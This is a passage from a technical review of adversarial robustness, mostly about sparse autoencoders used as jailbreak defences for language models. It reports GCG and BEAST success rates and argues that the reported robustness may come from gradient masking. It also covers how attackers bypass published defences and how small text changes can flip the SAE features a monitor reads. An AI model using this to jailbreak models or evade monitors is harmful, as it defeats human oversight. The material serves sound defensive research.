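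A certificate can express the same limitation exactly. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project an image onto its main principal components and apply randomised smoothing there. If the columns of U are the retained components and R is the certified radius among them, the prediction is safe for every change d with

‖Uᵀd‖₂ ≤ R

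The certificate covers changes of any size along the discarded components, but only up to R along the retained ones. For example, if U keeps the first of two coordinates and R is 0.2, the certificate covers the change (0.1, 5) but not (0.3, 0).

On CIFAR-10, keeping 450 of 3,072 components gave a clean accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. The median certified region had about 10¹²⁰² times the volume it had under ordinary smoothing. But the certified radius among the retained components was similar to the radius that ordinary smoothing certifies in all directions, so the gain in volume comes from the discarded components. An attacker needs only one direction that works, and the larger volume offers no extra protection if that direction lies among the retained components.

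The discarded components are a weakness, though a lesser one. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an undefended network using only the components outside the 620 that explain 99% of CIFAR-10's variance. To succeed about as often as ordinary PGD, the attack had to be allowed roughly four times as much change to each pixel. Removing these components therefore blocks attacks that need a relatively large change, but it may do little against an attacker who can succeed with a smaller change to the components that remain. A defence designed for attacks on a few pixels, which keeps an image's largest frequency coefficients, had a similar problem. Pfrommer and colleagues recount that Florian Tramèr and co-workers later broke it with adaptive attacks.

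### Separating robust features from fragile ones

High variance is only a rough guide to robustness, so a defender could instead select features by how easily an attack changes them. One option is to do this in the training data. Crawford and colleagues recount that Ilyas and colleagues built a training set intended to contain only robust features, and that ordinary training on it produced a classifier with some robustness. This approach may not stop Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs, which use no predictive feature that a defender could remove.

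Discarding fragile features can also reduce accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets and finds that fragile features alone can predict the correct label. A doctor would not see these features in the images, but a classifier that discarded them would lose useful information.

Several recent modules try to select features inside the network. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compare a number of them with their own, A3. CAS and CIFS identify fragile channels for each image and suppress them. FSR and FTA2C separate the fragile part of the features and try to recover useful information from it. A3 rescales every channel. It learns a mask that marks some channels, calculates the total activation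 s_1 and the activation s_2 of the marked channels, and sets

f = ln(1 + s_2) / ln(1 + s_1)

A3 then multiplies marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the marked channels hold 50 of a total activation of 100, f is 0.85, so the marked channels shrink to 15% and the others to 85%. During training, A3 also produces an amplified version with the opposite change, and the network learns to predict worse from it than from the attenuated version.

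The table gives accuracy in per cent for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, alone and with each module. The attack limit is 8/255:

| Module | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| FSR | 82.78 | 51.45 | 45.92 |
| FTA2C | 82.35 | 52.03 | 45.42 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

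Suppressing fragile channels with CAS or CIFS improves this network's accuracy under PGD but reduces it under the stronger AutoAttack. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack, which suggests that much of its apparent advantage comes from making PGD less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues were aware of this risk and used a differentiable mask to keep gradients informative. They cite k-WTA, an earlier defence that kept only the k largest activations in a layer. It seemed robust until other researchers found that the selection step hid useful gradients from the attacks.

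## A sparse autoencoder inserted into a language model

Like k-WTA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps only part of a layer's activity, but it selects learned components instead of single units. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether inserting an SAE into a language model makes the model harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

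Unlike Joseph and colleagues, who removed a chosen 1% of the SAE features in CLIP, Saiyed and colleagues do not select features to remove. At one layer, they replace the hidden representation h with the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, and pass this to the later layers. The language model's weights stay the same, and gradients pass through the SAE, so an attacker who knows the weights can still optimise an attack on the altered model. The only difference from the original model is that the later layers no longer receive the reconstruction error, h − ĥ.

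Inserting an SAE could stop an attack. Suppose the SAE has the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keeps only the larger coefficient, so it turns h = (1, 0.6) into ĥ = (1, 0). Suppose also that the model answers a harmful request whenever the second coordinate passed to its later layers exceeds 0.5. A jailbreak that raises h_2 from 0 to 0.6 works on the original model but fails on the altered one, because the SAE sets that coordinate back to zero.

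### Success rates with and without the SAE

Saiyed and colleagues inserted ready-made SAEs, with between about 16,000 and 131,000 components, into six models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They ran two white-box attacks, GCG and BEAST, on about 218 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Both attacks add a string of text, called a suffix, to the request, but only GCG uses the model's gradients. An attack's success rate is the share of requests that produce a harmful answer. For GCG, the median success rate across the six models was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. For BEAST, it was 19.35% without the SAE and 9.7% with it.

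The paper is inconsistent about what these figures measure. The main text describes an adaptive test, with each suffix optimised against the version of the model it was tested on. A figure caption describes a transfer test, in which the attacker prepares the suffix on the original model and then applies it to the altered one. The full results in the appendix settle the question for BEAST, because the adaptive results have medians of exactly 19.35% and 9.7%, while transfer would give 10.15% for the second figure. For GCG, the adaptive medians are 53.2% and 20.0%, close to the published pair, and transfer would give 13.85%. The headline test was therefore adaptive. The table shows the adaptive results in per cent, along with the rates for the same requests without a suffix:

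| Model | No suffix: original | No suffix: with SAE | GCG: original | GCG: with SAE | BEAST: original | BEAST: with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 23.9 | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 41.5 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 14.2 | 12.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 10.6 |
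| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 26.0 | 8.8 |

The SAE lowered GCG's success rate in every model. The BEAST results are less useful because, on four of the six original models, BEAST did worse than sending the request with no suffix, and on another it did no better.

GCG had the same problem once the SAE was in place. On the two Llama models with an SAE, suffixes optimised against the same model succeeded about half as often as no suffix, and on Mistral they made no difference. Suffixes optimised on the original Llama models succeeded more often on the SAE versions (22.5% and 18.1%) than suffixes optimised on the SAE versions themselves (14.2% and 5.5%). Optimising directly against the target should work at least as well as transferring suffixes from another model, so the direct search was probably working badly.

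An attacker can also choose whichever of the tested suffixes, or no suffix, works best on each model. The median success rate is then 25.0% with the SAE and 53.2% without it. The SAE still roughly halves the success rate, but the reduction is smaller than in the headline GCG figures. Trying every method on every request would raise both rates further.

Attacks also transferred less well between different models when both had an SAE. The median success rate fell from 8.75% to 2.65% for GCG and from 15.25% to 5.35% for BEAST. GCG suffixes made on SAE versions worked better on original models (12.65%) than suffixes made on original models did on SAE versions (7.5%). The last two figures include pairs in which both versions came from the same model, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

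On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the result depended on how the answers were judged. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to HarmBench's classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to WildGuard's. A simple check found no refusal phrases in 96.0% of the original models' answers and 96.9% of the SAE versions' answers, so the models were not refusing more often. If the answers did become less harmful, their content must have changed in some other way.

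### Sparsity and depth

Saiyed and colleagues then varied the number of components the SAE uses at a time. They report only transfer tests for this series, so it does not show how an attacker who knows about the SAE would fare. The table gives GCG success rates in per cent for Gemma-2 9B at layer 20:

| Average active components | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on original, tested with SAE | 0.9 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
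| Made with SAE, tested on original | 26.0 | 18.1 | 28.8 | 35.8 | 43.8 |

The results in the first row rise steadily as the SAE becomes less sparse, which Saiyed and colleagues describe as a dose–response relationship. They report the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where success was 0.5% with 32 or 64 active components and 2.3% with 128 or 256. That is a difference of roughly four answers out of about 218 requests.

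A sparser SAE usually reconstructs the activations less accurately, so this series varies both sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. As the number of active components rises, the altered model becomes more like the original, which alone should make suffixes transfer better in both directions. Even with 310 active components, the SAE reduced success from 77.3% to 21.2%. Comparing each SAE with random noise that disturbs the activations by the same amount could show whether sparsity itself matters.

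Depth had a large but uneven effect. In Gemma-2 9B, suffixes made on the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20, 8.1% at layer 30 and 51.4% at layer 35. The table gives the same transfer test for two other models:

| Layer | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 32.4 | 59.6 | 53.7 |

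Late layers gave the weakest protection. In Qwen, an SAE at layer 23 gave none compared with the original model, on which the same suffixes succeeded 58.8% of the time. The earliest layer was not the best in Qwen either. At layer 19, an attacker who optimised against the SAE version of Qwen succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for an attacker who ignored the SAE.

The choice of SAE may matter as much as its position. The Llama series used different SAEs from the main experiment. At layer 19 of the same model, the main experiment's SAE let through 22.5% of the original model's suffixes, while the Llama series' SAE let through 0.5%.

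### The cost to ordinary performance

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, and that usefulness is hard to measure because people use models for so many tasks. Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and utility, but they measure utility by how often the model answers harmful requests that have no suffix. With an SAE at layer 5 of Gemma-2 9B, this rate was 12.2%, which they count as a side effect of inserting the SAE so early. That is below the original model's 29.6% and is high only compared with the rates for SAEs at better layers. With an SAE at layer 27 of Llama, the rate was 23.9%. They recommend intermediate layers on this basis, but they report no results on ordinary questions, writing or code.

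Other researchers have measured how much the reconstruction disturbs a model's predictions, usually by the rise in cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rises of 0.080 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.089 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.115 for Qwen2.5 7B, which correspond to a fall of 8% to 11% in the typical probability of the correct token. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a much larger rise of 0.886 for the chat version of Gemma-2 2B, which corresponds to a 59% fall. Its SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* (2024), the public collection that Saiyed and colleagues also used for Gemma, though not necessarily with the same settings.

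The damage from inserting an SAE also depends on the text. In the vision-language model studied in *Line of Sight*, inserting an SAE at the image positions barely affected accuracy on questions about images. Inserting it at every position reduced accuracy to near chance and stopped the model from giving coherent answers, probably because the SAE was trained on captions and simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions. An adversarial suffix is also unlike ordinary text, so an SAE may reconstruct it badly.

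Some of the drop in harmful answers could therefore come from worse answers. Without any suffix, the average rate of harmful answers over the six models fell from 30.9% to 16.0%. For Llama 3.3 70B, suffixes optimised against the SAE version succeeded 42.7% of the time on the original model, about as often as suffixes made for the original, but only 5.5% of the time on the SAE version itself. The search had clearly found effective suffixes, so perhaps the SAE version began to comply but could no longer produce an answer that counted as harmful. Checking its accuracy on harmless questions of similar difficulty would help to test this.

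### A bottleneck or an unfinished search

Saiyed and colleagues attribute their results to a representational bottleneck. In their account, successful suffixes depend on a small shared set of components, and forcing the activations through a sparse code leaves the attacker fewer directions to exploit. The rival explanation is that successful suffixes still exist, but the attacks weren't tuned to the altered model or didn't run long enough to find them.

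The SAE limits what an attacker can learn from a gradient, because the gradient of the attacker's loss reaches h only through the active components. If 11 are active at a token position, the gradient there lies in a space of at most 11 dimensions, out of 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B. But a different text can activate different components, so this restricts the search from one starting point but not the full range of reconstructions an attacker could produce. In the two-component example, the gradient with respect to h_2 is zero at (1, 0.6) because the SAE has discarded that coefficient. An attacker who follows the gradient would not learn that raising h_2 to 1.1 would change the reconstruction to (0, 1.1) and make the jailbreak work.

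Saiyed and colleagues argue that the robustness cannot come from gradient masking, since attackers have full access to the gradients. The example shows that access doesn't rule out masking, because a gradient can be correct and still contain no information about components that are switched off.

The measurements of the search fit both explanations. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the SAE raised the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps of GCG from 0.50 to 0.80, and the attacker's average loss from 0.82 to 1.08. In Gemma-2 9B, the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and the loss from 0.38 to 0.61. So the search was less successful and its gradients changed less between steps, as one would expect if it was stuck.

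Under the bottleneck account, the gradients should also occupy fewer directions. Their effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the signal, fell from 1.88 to 1.72 in Llama, where it was already too low to compress much further. In Gemma it hardly changed (1.85 to 1.84), so this part of the evidence did not replicate.

The evidence for a shared set of components is also weak. Saiyed and colleagues compared the most active components for different suffixes by Jaccard similarity, the number of components two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity between suffixes was 0.36, which is what two lists of 100 would have if they shared 53 components (53/147). Suffixes clearly differ from random text, with an average similarity of 0.09. But the appendix gives a similarity of 0.33 between one random text and another, so suffixes resemble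 each other hardly more than random texts do.

A longer search should separate the two explanations. Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests. Suffixes made on the original model worked no better against the SAE version. Their success rate fell from 10% to 4% in Gemma and stayed at 34% in Llama. They conclude that longer optimisation does not easily get around the bottleneck. However, the suffixes were optimised against the original model, so the extra steps could simply have fitted them more closely to that model.

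The other half of the experiment points towards the rival explanation. With longer attacks, suffixes made on the SAE version succeeded more often against the original, rising from 32% to 38% in Gemma and from 24% to 64% in Llama. At least in Llama, the 500-step search used for the headline results was far from finished. Saiyed and colleagues do not report the most important figure, which is how often the longer attacks succeeded against the SAE version they were optimised for.

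### Other defences and stronger tests

Saiyed and colleagues discuss other defences but do not run them on the same models. One of these, Smoothed Embeddings, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words, and reportedly reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 0%. The evaluation was different, so we can't tell from these figures which defence is better, but they suggest that random noise can stop these suffixes too. Comparing the SAE with random noise, or with an SAE whose components are random, would show whether the learned components contribute anything.

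A second SAE defence offers a more direct comparison. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compare the SAE coefficients for the words of a harmful request when it appears alone and when it appears inside a jailbreak. They select the components that shift most consistently and, when the model runs, move those coefficients back. They also add the reconstruction error back in. Since the decoder is linear apart from a constant, everything else cancels and the result is

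h′ = h + c W_dec Δ

where W_dec is the decoder's matrix, Δ contains the average shifts of the selected components, with zeros elsewhere, and c sets the strength. The defence adds one fixed vector to the activations. It uses the SAE to find the vector, and no activation has to pass through a sparse code while the model is running. If c is zero, the model is unchanged, whereas Saiyed and colleagues' method always loses the reconstruction error.

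Assogba and colleagues tested four models on thirteen attacks. Their closest baseline adds a vector found from the ordinary activations, without an SAE. The SAE method balanced safety and usefulness better on all four models, and better preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency in 11 of 12 comparisons. It usually needed tens to hundreds of SAE components. When they selected the ordinary vector from the same matched words, increasing its strength no longer improved safety. The SAE therefore seems to help choose the direction, even without a bottleneck.

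The method still made the models worse in other ways, mostly at following instructions, which declined roughly in line with the gain in safety. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand changes made directly to its hidden representations, reached higher safety on three of the four models. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own representations of harmful content, did badly because its fluency was near zero on three models. But Assogba and colleagues rated fluency on answers to harmful requests, where Circuit Breakers is meant to disrupt the output. Both methods also used about twice as much training data.

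Assogba and colleagues also ran an adaptive test using PAIR, an automated attack that responds to the model's answers. Their method again did better than the ordinary vector. PAIR does not use the model's weights, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who optimises with the added vector in place.

There appears to be no independent test of either SAE defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 other defences for language models and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes similar failures among defences that work on hidden representations. When Carlini tested AmI, the face-recognition detector, it also proved weaker than it had first appeared.

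Independent tests may take a long time to appear. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that current attacks on language models are so inefficient, and the models so expensive to run, that few outside researchers will have the resources to check published defences. Rando and colleagues add that optimisation works poorly on text and that people still find better attacks by hand. A failed GCG attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier.

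### SAE features as evidence about an input

SAEs could also help a defender by showing what an input contains. SAEgis, for example, flags an image when certain components are active. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to a text can substantially shift its SAE features. An author with a reason to mislead could therefore switch a feature labelled "violence" on or off, so its state would be only weak evidence of whether the text is about violence.

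The model's own activations were much more stable. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on them to recognise a general property of the text, such as whether it was harmful. After the changes, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The information was still in h, although the list of SAE features had changed. A defender could therefore check the features against a probe. But the changes targeted the features, not the probes, and in image classifiers Fort and Lakshminarayanan reduced a probe's accuracy to zero by attacking it directly.

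Ordinary rewording also changes which features are most active. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, about 30% of the features on the most-active list dropped out, but none of the individual features they had selected switched on or off. When a writer has no reason to deceive, one strongly active feature may be a better guide than the exact list.

When an SAE is used only for monitoring, the model continues from h, so an attacker can change the features the monitor reads without changing what the model does. When the SAE is inserted into the model, the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so an attacker who switches off a feature also removes that component from their input. The features then describe exactly what those layers receive, though their labels may still be wrong. In an experiment on synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that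 three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A harmful request could therefore still reach the later layers through components whose labels look harmless.
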